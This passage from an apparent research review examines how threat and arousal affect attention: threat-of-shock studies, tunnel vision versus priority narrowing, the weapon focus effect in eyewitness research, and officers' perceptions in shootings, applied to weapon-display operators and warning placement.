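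Experiments with the threat of electric shock address this more directly. Healthy volunteers do the same task while expecting rare, unpredictable shocks and while knowing they are safe, so each person serves as their own comparison. Robinson, Vytal and colleagues (2013) reviewed these experiments in *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* and found that the threat of shock generally did not reproduce the poor control seen in anxious people and, if anything, improved control.

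In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, people under threat of shock were better at naming the ink colour of a conflicting word. In another experiment, volunteers who had to press a button for frequent signals and hold back for rare ones made fewer mistaken presses under threat. Robinson and colleagues suggest that threat may narrow attention and so exclude distractions, as Easterbrook proposed.

The findings are mixed. Choi and colleagues asked people to identify pictures of houses and buildings while ignoring words printed across them, and the threat of shock made performance worse when word and picture conflicted. Robinson and colleagues think this task was too easy to occupy attention fully, leaving people free to process the distracting words. The error rate in safe periods was about 3 percent, compared with 14 percent in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Their explanation is plausible,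 but they proposed it after seeing the results. In an antisaccade experiment by Cornwell and colleagues, threat made people worse at looking away from a stimulus and better at looking towards it, as attentional control theory predicts.

A weapon crew resembles the volunteers in these experiments more than students chosen for their anxious disposition, because the threat comes from the situation. But the volunteers had no control over the shocks, which were unrelated to their task. A supervisor facing a missile is working on the threat itself, so fear and the main task may direct attention to the same symbol.

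Attentional control theory also predicts that anxious people find it hard to stop looking at threatening things, which could keep a supervisor's eyes on a hostile label. Real danger may have a different effect here too. Robinson and colleagues cite studies of people in simulated combat or exposed to rocket attacks, who tended to direct attention away from threatening material. But that material consisted of test items, such as unpleasant words, which are much safer to ignore than an incoming missile, so the finding may not apply to real threats.

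### Whether a demanding task protects attention

According to attentional control theory, anxious people do worse as tasks become harder because they run out of spare effort, but some recent experiments do not show this. Basanovic and colleagues had students remember six different digits on some trials and one digit repeated six times on others. The harder version should have widened the gap between anxious and calm students, but it did not. Across both groups, the antisaccade cost was slightly smaller with the harder digits (87 milliseconds) than with the easier ones (95).

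Stanković, Allenmark and Shi (2024) go further in *High task demand in dual-target paradigm redirects experimentally increased anxiety* and argue that a hard task can protect anxious people from distraction. They tested 31 students in two sessions. The students watched shark attack scenes from the film *The Shallows* in one session and a documentary about the Great Wall of China in the other. They then searched a ring of eight shapes for the two that differed from the rest and decided whether the lines inside them pointed the same way. On half the trials, one of the other shapes was red instead of green. The red shape was conspicuous but irrelevant, much like a flashing maintenance symbol.

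The shark film raised state anxiety by about 15 points on a scale from 20 to 80. The red shape slowed the students, but no more when they were anxious than when they were calm. Average response times were 1,321 milliseconds in the anxious session and 1,344 in the neutral one, and accuracy was about 88 percent in both. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference in speed by about five to one.

The study therefore suggests that the anxiety had no effect, but it does not support the explanation in its title. Stanković and colleagues did not test an easier version of the task, so they could not show that difficulty protected the students. They acknowledge that the anxiety may have faded quickly, or that modern viewers may be used to frightening films. The students were also in no danger, even if the shark frightened them.

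The disagreement affects what to expect in a mass attack. If demanding work crowds out worry, a busy supervisor may concentrate better than one waiting for the first missile. If anxious people stay accurate only through extra effort, the same workload could make them fail. Both could be true at different levels of difficulty, but these experiments did not test enough levels to find one at which the effect reverses.

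### Relearning when the situation changes

Supervisors also have to recognise when a habit formed earlier in the watch no longer suits the situation. In *Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability*, Bukowski, Vaquero and colleagues (2026) studied a simple form of this problem in 24 students with high trait anxiety and 30 with low trait anxiety. The students saw five arrows in a row and reported the direction of the middle one. People answer more slowly when the outer arrows point the other way.

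The arrows appeared either above or below the centre of the screen. In one position the outer arrows agreed with the middle one on 80 percent of trials, and in the other on 20 percent. Nobody had to learn this rule, but people usually become better, without trying, at ignoring the outer arrows in the position where they often conflict with the middle one. After 200 trials, the experimenters swapped the percentages between the two positions.

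Both groups learned the first arrangement about equally well. Conflicting arrows interfered less in the high-conflict position, by 28 milliseconds in the anxious group and 22 in the less anxious group. After the swap, the less anxious students adjusted to the new arrangement, with a difference of 30 milliseconds. The anxious students showed no adjustment, with a difference of −4 milliseconds.

Bukowski and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and describe it as exploratory. The groups did not differ in errors, and the evidence was weaker when the researchers combined speed and accuracy into one score. The groups also reported similar state anxiety on the day, so the result concerns disposition rather than fear in the moment.

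In a second experiment, the researchers gave some students a series of unsolvable problems, which made them feel they had little control. These students did not learn even the first arrangement. They reported no more arousal than students given solvable problems, which suggests that feeling helpless can affect attention without raising arousal.

Similarly, a supervisor on a ship may check fast tracks from the north less carefully after a week in which nearly all of them were missiles. If friendly jets then begin to return by the same route, the supervisor has to start checking carefully again. But a crew can hear about such a change in a briefing, whereas nobody told the students about the swap. The experiment is therefore more relevant to habits of looking than to what a crew knows about the tactical situation.

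### Perception and action under pressure

Attentional control theory was designed for mental tasks in laboratories. In 2012 the Dutch movement scientists Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans extended it to people who have to perceive and act under pressure, such as athletes and police officers. Their model identifies three points at which state anxiety can interfere. Anxious people may attend more to threatening things, interpret what they see as more threatening, and become more ready to respond as if the threat were real.

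A supervisor could go wrong at any of these points. They might look only at the hostile label, or see the altitude but interpret the climb as a missile's manoeuvre. They might also suspect that the aircraft is friendly and still feel a strong urge to let the engagement continue. Only the first error is a failure to notice a cue, so an alert that draws the supervisor's eyes to the altitude might not correct the other two.

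In the model, extra effort can also help people concentrate on the task, suppress their reaction to the threat, or reduce the anxiety itself. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans have tested related ideas in training trials with police officers. For a weapon console, the parts of the model about attention and interpretation are probably more useful than those about movement, since pressing a veto button takes little physical skill.

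Vine, Moore and Wilson (2016), in *An Integrative Framework of Stress, Attention, and Visuomotor Performance*, objected that the model does not explain precisely how pressure makes a person anxious. Like Dismukes and colleagues, they argued that the effect of pressure depends on whether people think they can cope. People who think they can keep their two attention systems in balance, while those who think they can't feel threatened, and stimulus-driven attention takes over. Two operators in the same attack could therefore attend to different things.

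### Distracted or narrowed

Easterbrook's hypothesis and attentional control theory often predict the same result. Both can explain why the men in Weltman's fake pressure chamber missed lights at the edge of the mask. A test that distinguishes the two theories needs cues that are important but inconspicuous, or conspicuous but unimportant, as in the first three rows of this table.

| Cue | Easterbrook's hypothesis | Attentional control theory |
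|---|---|---|
| Flashing maintenance symbol that the operator knows to be irrelevant | The operator ignores it | It keeps drawing the operator's eyes |
| Small, steady altitude figure that the operator ranks high | The operator uses it until arousal is very high | The operator may miss it or check it late |
| Loud order to cease fire that the operator ranks low because such orders are rare | The operator misses it | The operator probably notices it |
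| Dim IFF fault light that the operator ranks low | The operator misses it | The operator misses it |

Eysenck and colleagues found six studies, published between 1968 and 1989, in which the secondary material was at least as conspicuous as the main material. In one, people briefly saw seven items at different distances from where they were looking. Anxious people remembered the nearest items as well as calm people did, and the farthest ones better. In two others, electric shocks or unsettling music made people less likely to perceive a central signal earlier than an equally conspicuous one at the edge. These results are the opposite of what Easterbrook's hypothesis predicts.

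But the comparison depends on a fair measure of conspicuousness. Eysenck and colleagues count the lights in Weltman's chamber as less conspicuous than the rings, because the lights were infrequent and off to the side while the rings required continuous attention. Yet a sudden flash is a standard example of something that captures attention. If researchers can classify a flash either way after seeing the results, attentional control theory has the same circularity problem as Easterbrook's central and peripheral cues.

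Eye movements provide a more direct test, because people should look around more if they are distracted and less if their attention has narrowed. In a driving simulator, Janelle and colleagues found that anxious drivers did worse than calm drivers on a secondary task at the edge of vision, even though they looked towards the edge far more often when distractions appeared there.

Vine and colleagues found a similar result in professional pilots who faced an engine failure on take-off during a mandatory licence check in a simulator. Pilots who saw the task as a threat flew less accurately, looked at more areas of the cockpit and spent more time on irrelevant ones. This pattern looks more like distraction than tunnel vision, and it appeared in trained people using a complex display. But the finding is a correlation. Less skilled pilots may have had good reason to feel threatened, and some of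 the extra looking may have been a search for what had gone wrong.

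## Whether stress shrinks the visual field or drops low-priority information

The benefit of placing a warning closer to a frightened operator's gaze depends on whether stress shrinks the visual field or makes the operator drop low-priority information. Many experiments cannot distinguish the two effects because the cue farther from the gaze was also the unimportant one, like the light at the edge of the mask in Weltman's chamber study. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary position and priority separately, with some important cues far from the gaze and some unimportant ones near it, and then compare calm people with stressed people.

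### Crossing position with priority

The table applies this test to an air-defence supervisor looking at a hostile symbol. Each cell gives a cue and the kind of narrowing that would make a threatened supervisor miss the cue more often than a calm one.

| | High priority for the supervisor | Low priority for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the gaze** | Closing speed printed beside the symbol: neither kind | IFF fault light beside the symbol: priority narrowing only |
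| **Far from the gaze** | Altitude figure at the edge of the screen: spatial tunnel vision only | Data-link status line at the edge of the screen: both kinds |

Calm people also miss distant cues more often than near ones, so only a wider gap under stress is evidence of tunnel vision. For example, if threat raises supervisors' miss rates from 10 to 15 percent for near cues and from 20 to 50 percent for distant ones, the gap grows from 10 points to 35, which suggests tunnel vision. Statisticians call this an interaction between stress and position. An interaction between stress and priority would suggest priority narrowing.

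If threat instead raises the figures to 30 and 40 percent, the gap is still 10 points. Researchers call an equal loss at all angles general interference. It can easily look like tunnel vision when the near signals are so obvious that even a distracted person catches them all, because the loss then shows up only for the distant ones. To avoid this, an experimenter can make the distant signals larger or brighter until calm people detect them as often as the near ones.

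*Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, a 2022 review, describes studies in which anxious or stressed drivers made less use of peripheral information. It suggests that anxiety and stress make this information harder, but not impossible, to perceive, partly because some studies of heavy mental load cast doubt on tunnel vision.

### Heat, noise and distant lights

The classic evidence for spatial tunnel vision is A. E. Bursill's 1958 experiment, described in Pearson's *The Effect of Arousal on a Selective Attention Task* (1982). People spent an hour in a room at either 16–21°C or 35–41°C. Their main task was to keep two pointers aligned, and they also pressed a button whenever one of several lights flashed to the side. People in the hot room missed more lights, and the increase was largest at the widest angles. Bursill concluded that the field of awareness had funnelled inwards.

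But heat had this effect only when the pointers were hard to follow. If heat shrank the visual field itself, it should have had the same effect during an easy task.

Hockey repeated the experiment in 1970 with loud noise instead of heat. Noise made people better at tracking and at detecting the central lights, but worse at detecting the outer ones. Hockey suspected that the lights' position mattered less than where people had come to expect flashes.

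In Hockey's next experiment, each light stayed on until the person responded, and he measured reaction times. In one condition, all the lights were equally likely to come on. In the other, signals came from the central lights, 20 degrees from the middle, four times as often as from those at 50 and 80 degrees. Noise sped up responses to the central lights and slowed responses to the outer ones only when the central lights were more likely. When all were equally likely, noise did not speed up responses to the central lights.

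Hockey also tested people who had gone without sleep, which lowers arousal. They got worse at tracking and at detecting the frequent central lights, but no worse at detecting the rare outer ones. In *Individual differences in performance changes due to loud noise*, Hockey concluded that noise amplifies whatever priorities a person already has, "a more general effect than a narrowing of the visual field".

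Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results. Forster and Grierson (1978) used Hockey's laboratory and equipment but found no significant effect of noise. They tested only eight people, and a later calculation showed they needed 32 for an 85 percent chance of detecting the effect. The equipment had also changed since Hockey used it, which made the tracking much harder. Hartley (1981) found the same pattern of reaction times as Hockey, but noise made his participants worse at tracking, not better. The effect on the lights may well be real, but it seems to depend on details of the task.

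### Important cues far from the gaze

Hockey never made the outer lights the likely ones, so his experiments did not test cues that are important but distant. Forster and Grierson made the outer lights the likely ones and found that noise did not increase the advantage of the expected lights.

In Pearson's full test, students watched a screen and pressed a key when a dot appeared, either in the centre or on a circle around it. The circle had a radius of 1.1, 6.85 or 13.25 degrees. In some blocks 120 of the 144 dots appeared in the centre, and in others most appeared on the circle. Each student did the task once in soft noise (70 decibels) and once in loud noise (100 decibels).

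The 17 students in the analysis responded faster to central dots than to outer ones, and faster to dots in the expected place. Noise changed neither difference. Broadbent had suggested that noise has its greatest effect in long sessions, so Pearson repeated the experiment with hour-long sessions and analysed results from another 16 students. Noise again changed neither difference. Responses were slightly slower overall in loud noise, as would be expected if noise interfered with performance generally, but this could easily be due to chance.

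These results are weak evidence against both kinds of narrowing, because the students only had to watch for dots, whereas Bursill's effect depended on a demanding main task. The groups were also small, and nobody was under threat.

The distances from the point of gaze also differed greatly. On a screen 70 centimetres away, Pearson's widest circle would be about 16 centimetres from that point, whereas Hockey's outermost lights were almost beside the viewer's head. Pearson's result is therefore more relevant to moving a figure within one screen, and Hockey's to a status panel or a neighbouring console.

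Later noise experiments are no clearer. Spencer (1987), in *Effects of Noise on Visual Orienting*, found that 90-decibel noise had no effect on the advantage of expected targets when a central cue indicated where a target was likely to appear. Britton and Delay (1989), in *Effects of noise on a simple visual attentional task*, found that 30 people detected peripheral lights best in continuous noise and worst in noise that pulsed ten times a second. If the pattern of the noise matters this much, loud noise may not be a good substitute for fear in experiments.

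Two experiments that used threat give some support to priority narrowing. In Cornsweet's 1969 study, people made better use of warning lights when they faced electric shocks, even though the lights were 90 degrees to the left and right of where they were looking. If their visual field had shrunk, they should have lost sight of these lights first.

The 1983 study *Cognitive tunneling* placed its primary task at the edge of vision. The experimenters predicted that being judged by an audience would not slow the volunteers' responses, and they measured pulse rate to check that the audience raised their arousal. The results only partially supported the prediction, so the study is weak evidence that a task's position in the visual field doesn't matter.

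### Practice and physical strain

A demanding main task can make people worse at seeing lights off to the side even without stress. In the National Research Council's *Visual Search* (1973), the psychologist Herschel Leibowitz described an experiment in which people looked straight ahead in darkness and reported dim lights 20 to 90 degrees to the side. When they also had to press a button each time the central light went out, the side lights had to be about two to ten times brighter before people noticed them. Most of this loss occurred in the nearer part of the periphery, with little beyond 65 degrees, whereas tunnel vision should cause more loss farther out.

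Much of the loss was temporary. In a follow-up by Abernethy, the experimenters told people whenever they missed a light and showed it again more brightly. People needed lights about 100 times brighter in the first of five sessions than in the last. They got no worse at the central task as they got better at detecting the lights. Their eyes had not changed, so they had presumably learned to spread their attention more widely.

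Leibowitz and colleagues then tested eight people in a chamber at 41°C. They walked on a treadmill in 20-minute spells over six hours, and in some sessions they lost 5 percent of their body weight. More than 7,000 reaction times showed no effect of heat or dehydration on responses to central or peripheral lights. Some participants then ran until they reached their maximum heart rate, and their responses still did not change.

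This result seems to contradict Bursill, but the central task, reporting a light about six times a minute, was much easier. Leibowitz attributed the result to the participants' practice and to the lights being a welcome break from walking. The experiment shows that extreme bodily activation does not always narrow attention, but it does not show how people respond to fear. Leibowitz warned that the research had not tested a wide range of emotional stress.

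### Arousal as an amplifier

Mather and Sutherland developed an idea close to Hockey's in *Arousal-Biased Competition in Perception and Memory* (2011). Cues compete for limited attention, and a cue can gain priority because it stands out or because it matters to the person's goals. According to the theory, arousal amplifies differences in priority, so high-priority cues get more attention and low-priority ones get less.

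A simple formula, which is not the theory's own, illustrates this. Give each cue a weight *w* for its priority from both sources combined, and let *g* stand for arousal:

share of attention for a cue = *w*^*g* ÷ the sum of *w*^*g* over all cues

Let *g* be 1 for a calm supervisor and 2 for an aroused one. The weights are invented.

| Cue | Weight | Share when calm | Share when aroused |
|---|---|---|---|
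| Hostile symbol | 4 | 50% | 73% |
| Altitude figure | 2 | 25% | 18% |
| IFF fault light | 1 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Voice report of a friendly jet | 1 | 12.5% | 4.5% |

The formula has no term for distance, so moving the fault light next to the symbol helps only if the move increases the light's weight. Suppose a designer makes the light flash, which raises its weight to 4. Its share is then 36 percent when the supervisor is calm and 43 percent when they are aroused, so arousal makes the warning more noticeable. But the flashing also reduces the altitude figure's share when the supervisor is aroused from 18 to 11 percent, which could make that figure easier to miss.

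Unlike attentional control theory, this theory implies that arousal favours whichever cue already has the highest weight, whether that cue is conspicuous or important. Researchers have to measure the weights before they add stress, or the theory becomes as circular as dividing cues into central and peripheral after the fact.

Lee, Itti and Mather (2012), in *Evidence for Arousal-Biased Competition in Perceptual Learning*, tested the theory on 20 people who searched for a line with a particular tilt among 24 others. For half of them, the other lines had a very different tilt, so the target stood out. For the other half, the tilts were nearly the same. Unpleasant pictures shown during the task helped people learn the target's exact tilt when it stood out. When it did not, the pictures made their learning less precise, although they chose the correct tilt about as often. The experiment measured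 learning and did not test whether people notice a warning in time.

A more direct test gave conflicting results. In 2012 Sutherland and Mather played people an unpleasant or neutral sound and then briefly showed them three dark letters and five pale ones. After unpleasant sounds, people reported more of the dark letters and fewer of the pale ones. In *Effects of arousal on biased competition in attention and short-term memory*, Ásgeirsson and Nieuwenhuis repeated the test on 39 people using pictures and on 40 using the original sounds. Their data favoured no effect by about 13 to one with pictures and 10 to one with sounds.

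The pictures and sounds do seem to have been arousing, because they changed brain activity in two further groups. Yet when Ásgeirsson and Nieuwenhuis applied their own analysis to the original data from 110 people, the result favoured the theory by 12 to one. They could not explain why the results differed, and they still think arousal strengthens existing biases in some circumstances. The theory plausibly explains how a threatened operator misses weak cues, but it is not reliable enough to predict which ones.

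### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Threat may also change what people can see at a single position. Lojowska, Gladwin and colleagues (2015), in *Freezing Promotes Perception of Coarse Visual Features*, showed 34 people striped patches for 40 milliseconds, 4 degrees to the left or right of a dot. A red dot meant a 50 percent chance of an electric shock, and a green one meant safety. People reported which way the stripes leaned, and the computer adjusted the lean until they were right about 75 percent of the time. Needing a smaller lean to reach that accuracy meant they could see the stripes better.

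Under threat, people got better at judging broad stripes (by 0.40 standard deviations) and worse at judging narrow ones (by 0.35), both small to moderate effects. The broad and narrow stripes appeared in the same places and mattered equally to the task, so neither a shrunken visual field nor the loss of low-priority information explains the difference.

People whose hearts slowed more under threat improved more on the broad stripes. Lojowska and colleagues link this slowing to freezing, a defensive state in which an animal stays still and takes in information. A low heart rate therefore does not prove that an operator is calm.

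The result is fragile. The researchers had excluded six people with symptoms of depression, and when they included those people in the analysis, the difference between broad and narrow stripes was no longer significant. It became significant again when they adjusted for symptom severity.

If the effect is real, a threatened operator might see the outline of an aircraft well but misread a small altitude figure close to it. Enlarging the numerals could then help more than moving them. However, the patches were off to the side, so an operator who looks straight at the figure may have no difficulty reading it.

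### Missing what is in plain sight

Eye-tracking studies of inattentional blindness also suggest that placing an object in central vision does not guarantee that people will notice it, since they can look directly at an unexpected object and still miss it. Wulff and Thomas (2021), in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, reviewed research on inattentional blindness and found no experiment that had directly manipulated stress. Researchers had instead made the unexpected object itself threatening, which tests whether danger attracts attention, not whether a frightened person misses more.

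Even the results on whether people notice unexpected threats conflict. In one experiment, 81 percent of people noticed an unexpected drawing of a spider, and 53 percent noticed a drawing of a hypodermic needle. In a similar one, 52 percent noticed a picture of a spider, and 58 percent noticed a flower. In a third, people noticed guns and other threatening objects more often than harmless ones during an easy task (60 versus 35 percent), but the difference was not reliable during a harder task (35 versus 19 percent).

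The study closest to weapon display monitoring tested military personnel who monitor security cameras. Sixty-one percent of them missed a woman who put down a suspicious package and looked into the camera, compared with 50 percent of novices, but the difference was not reliable. The package was relevant to their job and plainly visible, but they were not expecting it. They were not under threat, so the study shows how often trained observers miss such things without it.

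### Where to put a warning

The evidence slightly favours the view that stress drops low-priority information over the view that it shrinks the visual field. Hockey found that noise gave the central lights an advantage only when signals were more likely to appear there, and Cornsweet's study suggests that threatened people keep using distant cues that they need. Pearson's experiments tested position and priority together, but noise affected neither, and the experiments did not involve threat. General interference could also explain the results, since few of these studies made near and distant signals equally easy to detect.

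Moving a warning towards the centre helps even calm people, who notice cues faster when they are near the centre. If threat causes spatial tunnel vision, the move should help most when the operator is frightened. If threat causes general interference, the warning keeps its usual advantage, but the operator still misses more than when calm. If threat causes priority narrowing, the operator may look straight at the fault light beside the hostile symbol and disregard it.

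The centre of a weapon display also has little room. Each warning there competes with the others and may cover part of the target. A designer might do better to leave the altitude figure where it is and make checking it part of the main task, by requiring the supervisor to read it aloud before confirming an engagement.

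## The weapon focus effect in eyewitness research

Psychologists have found that witnesses to crimes often describe and recognise an offender less accurately if the offender held a weapon. They call this the weapon focus effect, and the usual explanation is that witnesses look at the weapon instead of the person. A gun may compete for attention with everything else in view, much as a hostile symbol on a display competes with an altitude figure. If so, a drone operator watching a man who seems to carry a rifle might take in less about him and the people around him.

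In the best-known demonstration, *Some Facts About 'Weapon Focus'*, Loftus, Loftus and Messo (1987) showed 36 students slides of a scene in a fast-food restaurant. Half saw a customer point a gun at the cashier, and the other half saw the customer hand over a cheque. Each slide lasted 1.5 seconds, and the gun or cheque was in view for a total of about 6 seconds. An eye tracker showed that students looked at the gun more often and for longer than at the cheque. In a second experiment with 80 students, those who saw the gun were less likely to pick the customer out of 12 photographs and did worse on a written test.

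Loftus and colleagues did not report how long the students looked at the customer. The students who looked more at the gun could have looked less at the cashier or the counter, so the eye movements alone do not explain why they forgot the customer's face. In 2013, Biggs, Brockmole and Witt found better evidence of a trade-off, using unrelated photographs of people holding objects. Viewers looked longer at the object and less at the person's face when the object was a weapon than when it was harmless.

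### Threat or surprise

Loftus and colleagues suggested two explanations. The threat hypothesis is that the weapon frightens witnesses and their attention narrows to it. This applies Easterbrook's idea that arousal reduces the number of cues people use. The unusual-item hypothesis is that a gun attracts attention because it is out of place in a restaurant. In a 1978 experiment by Geoffrey Loftus and Norman Mackworth, people looked sooner and longer at out-of-place objects, such as an octopus in a drawing of a farm, than at objects that belonged there, such as a tractor.

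A gun in a restaurant is both threatening and surprising, so studies that use one cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses. Kerri Pickel separated them by using objects that were surprising but harmless. In experiments published in 1998, people gave poorer descriptions of someone who carried an unusual object, such as a whole raw chicken, and how threatening the object was seemed to matter much less. Mitchell and colleagues got a similar result with a man who took a stick of celery out of his briefcase.

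Pickel also tested the effect of weapons that people would expect to see. In a 1999 study, people watched a video of an armed man talking to a woman at either a shooting range or a baseball ground. They described him less accurately when he was at the baseball ground. In another version he was dressed as a policeman or a priest, and the gun did not worsen people's memory of the policeman.

The shooting-range result does not clearly separate surprise from threat, because a man at a range has an innocent reason to hold a gun and so is both less surprising and less frightening. The chicken and the celery are surprising but not threatening, so those results show that surprise can be enough to produce the effect, though threat may still add to it.

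Hope and Wright (2006), in *Beyond Unusual?*, found some evidence that seeing a weapon slows responses on a second task. They showed 45 students slides of a man in a small grocery shop who took a gun, a feather duster or a wallet from his jacket. Numbers flashed up below the pictures, and the students had to press a key whenever one was odd. They responded more slowly when the gun or the duster was on the screen than when the wallet was, with no reliable difference between the gun and the duster.

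After 20 minutes of arithmetic, the students answered yes-or-no questions about the man's appearance. Those who had seen the wallet got 82 percent right, compared with 70 percent for the duster and 59 percent for the gun, which is not far above guessing. The difference between the gun and the duster was reliable only after Hope and Wright took the students' confidence into account. But 93 percent of the students who saw the gun could name it, compared with 67 percent for the duster and 60 percent for the wallet.

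### How large the effect is

Steblay (1992), in *Meta-Analytic Review of the Weapon Focus Effect*, combined 19 tests with 2,082 participants and found a small effect on identifying the offender in a line-up (effect size 0.13). Fawcett, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Of guns and geese*, found a larger effect across memory tests in general (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average witness who saw a weapon scored lower than about 70 percent of witnesses who did not.

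The effect was strongest when the weapon was in view for 10 to 60 seconds, when somebody used it in a threatening way, and when the memory test came soon afterwards. It was about the same size in laboratories, simulations and real events. Fawcett and colleagues also found that harmless unusual objects impaired memory as much as weapons did. They suggested that surprise might itself raise arousal, in which case the two hypotheses would describe one process, or that threat and surprise might contribute separately.

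A 2016 meta-analysis by Kocab and Sporer also found similar effects for weapons and harmless unusual objects, and a larger effect when the weapon appeared in a crime. Whether people saw slides, a video or a live event made no difference. Knives and other weapons harmed memory more than guns did, although Kocab and Sporer had expected the opposite. They suggested that knives are more frightening because they can cause more gruesome injuries, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

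Researchers have recently had trouble reproducing the effect. *Four (and a half) preregistered failures to replicate the weapon focus effect* (2026) describes five preregistered experiments with 1,316 participants in total, which used slides and videos that had produced the effect in earlier studies. None showed a significant effect on descriptions or line-up choices, and in some, people remembered an armed offender better than an unarmed one.

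All five experiments took place online, where people may pay less attention or watch on small screens, so the effect might still be real in other settings. But the failures cast doubt on the figure of 0.53. If journals were more likely to publish experiments that found the effect than those that didn't, the average of the published results would be too high. An earlier review, *Looking down the barrel of a gun*, had concluded that the effect was robust.

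### Where people look in a video

Slides and photographs are poor models of a live feed because nothing in them moves. In *Revisiting the role of attention in the “weapon focus effect”*, Körner, Faul and Nuthmann (2023) therefore used a silent video of a man robbing two others, and tracked the eyes of 68 people in Germany as they watched it. The robber was in view for about 32 seconds and held either a gun or a mobile phone.

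Viewers looked at the gun for about 12 percent of the time and at the phone for about 10 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent about 40 percent of the time looking at the robber in both versions, so the gun did not draw their gaze away from him. The gun also had no effect on how well they remembered his appearance.

When Körner and colleagues turned the video into slides and showed them to another 56 people, the gun did attract more gaze than the phone (13 versus 9 percent). This reproduces the 1987 result and suggests that the effect depends partly on using still pictures. But the extra looks at the gun did not reduce the time people spent looking at the robber. In a third experiment, run online with 266 people and the original soundtrack, they again found no harm to memory.

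One result from the videos did resemble narrowing. People who saw the gun spent about 20 percent of the time looking at parts of the scene other than the robber, the victims and the object, compared with 23 percent for those who saw the phone. They also tended to look at the same person at the same moment. The gun seems to have made them follow the robbery more closely and look slightly less at the rest of the room.

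Körner, Faul and Nuthmann (2024), in *Is a knife the same as a plunger?*, then designed a video to make the effect as large as possible. It showed a woman robbing a man while holding a knife, a water bottle or a plunger, and she was in view for about 12 seconds. Earlier studies had found larger effects for knives and for female offenders. The table gives the average share of viewing time for 162 people in the laboratory, a third of whom saw each object.

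| Where people looked | Knife | Water bottle | Plunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber's head | 36% | 43% | 41% |
| Robber's body | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| Object in her hand | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| Victim | 19% | 17% | 20% |
| Elsewhere | 20% | 19% | 20% |

People looked at the knife for no longer than at the bottle, about 1.3 seconds each. But with the knife, their gaze moved from the robber's face to her body. Körner and colleagues suggest that viewers were watching for signs that she was about to use it, such as an arm movement. The plunger did not cause this shift, so threat explains it better than surprise does. The knife and the plunger each briefly drew extra looks near the start, but people did not look at either for longer overall.

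Memory for the robber's appearance was about 77 or 78 percent accurate whichever object she held. When 228 other people watched the same videos online, those who heard the soundtrack remembered her less accurately when she held the knife (77 percent) or the plunger (75 percent) than when she held the bottle (80 percent). Among those who watched without sound, accuracy did not differ reliably between the objects.

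Sound alone cannot explain this, because people in the laboratory also heard the soundtrack and showed no effect. Körner and colleagues think the online result may be due to chance. Accuracy was 75 to 78 percent in every other group across the two experiments, so the people who saw the bottle with sound may have done unusually well.

### From witnesses to weapon operators

Almost all of this research measures what people remember after an event, whereas an operator has to notice things while there is still time to act. A poor memory score does not show that a person missed something at the time, since an operator may see a child, abandon the strike and later be unable to describe the child's clothes. An operator may also notice the child too late to stop the strike and still remember the scene vividly.

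The number task in Hope and Wright's experiment is the closest of these tests to detection during an event. It suggests a weapon on the screen can delay the response to an unrelated signal nearby. But only one odd number appeared while the gun, duster or wallet was on the screen, so the result depends on a single key press from each student. The task also measured response time rather than how often people missed the signal. A feather duster caused a similar delay.

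Surprise should matter less to operators, because they expect to see weapons. Pickel's results with the shooting range and the policeman support this, although they concern witnesses' memory. The viewers in the German studies seem to have had similar expectations, since they rated the gun as less unusual in a robbery than the phone, and the knife as less unusual than the bottle. However, the questionnaire had already told them they had watched a robbery. None of these experiments tested people whose job is to look for weapons.

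If unusual things attract attention, an operator who watches armed men all day might look longer at somebody hanging out washing beside them. That would help protect civilians, but these experiments did not test it. Unlike a witness, the operator also has a reason to search for weapons, and might keep studying an ambiguous object to decide whether it is a rifle or a spade.

Such a search would probably be deliberate. Flowe, Hope and Hillstrom (2013), in *Oculomotor Examination of the Weapon Focus Effect*, had 34 students look as quickly as possible at a picture that appeared to one side. Their eyes took 339 milliseconds to start moving towards a gun, 341 towards a tomato and 332 towards a pocket watch, so a gun shown by itself did not attract the eyes unusually fast. Flowe and colleagues concluded that context may matter, since a gun is more threatening when somebody might use it. If operators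 look at weapons mainly to learn what the holder will do, a clear instruction to check the surroundings might be enough to redirect them.

A suspected weapon in a drone video could still draw attention away from the people nearby. In the robbery videos, viewers did not look less at the victims when the robber was armed, and with the knife they looked slightly more at the victim's body. But the victims were central to the action, and nobody stood uninvolved at the edge of the picture, as many civilians do in strike videos. The drop from 23 to 20 percent in looks at the rest of the scene suggests that viewers might pay less attention to such a person, but the knife video showed no such drop.

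Aerial video also differs from these films in ways that could change the result, and none of the experiments described here used it. An operator can seldom see a face from above, so there may be no shift from face to body. The object may be only a few pixels wide, and identifying it could take far longer than the second or so that viewers spent on the knife. The experiments are even less relevant to an air-defence supervisor, who usually sees a symbol rather than a weapon in somebody's hand.

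The viewers were not under much threat either. In the online experiment with the gun, people rated the gun 9.2 out of 10 for threat but rated their own arousal only 2.4 out of 5. They recognised that it was dangerous to the people in the video, but they were in no danger themselves and were not responsible for protecting anyone. The research is therefore better evidence about how people look at dangerous objects than about how fear affects where they look.

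Körner and colleagues also asked participants in their 2023 eye-tracking experiments to estimate where they had looked. On average, participants thought they had looked most at the victims, but they had looked most at the robber. If investigators ask a crew after a strike what they were looking at, even honest answers may be just as unreliable.

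## What police officers and soldiers fail to see and hear in shootings

Unlike people who watch a filmed robbery in a laboratory, police officers who shoot someone are usually in danger or responsible for somebody who is. Researchers cannot stage such events, so they ask officers afterwards what they saw and heard. Many officers report tunnel vision. Even more report auditory exclusion, which means hearing loud sounds such as gunfire or shouts faintly or not at all.

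### What officers report

The best-known figures come from *Perceptual and Memory Distortion During Officer-Involved Shootings* (Artwohl, 2002), a survey of 157 officers from several agencies. Of these, 84 percent reported diminished sound and 79 percent tunnel vision, which Artwohl defined as a loss of peripheral vision. One officer said that without the recoil they would not have known their gun was working.

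Seventy-one percent of officers also saw some things with unusual clarity, and 16 percent heard some sounds as louder than normal. Since 79 percent reported tunnel vision, at least half must have reported both tunnel vision and heightened clarity. One officer was puzzled to see what looked like beer cans floating past with the word "Federal" printed on the bottom. They were spent casings from the gun of the officer alongside. The casings had no bearing on the fight, so this looks more like distraction by a conspicuous object than narrowing to the most important cue.

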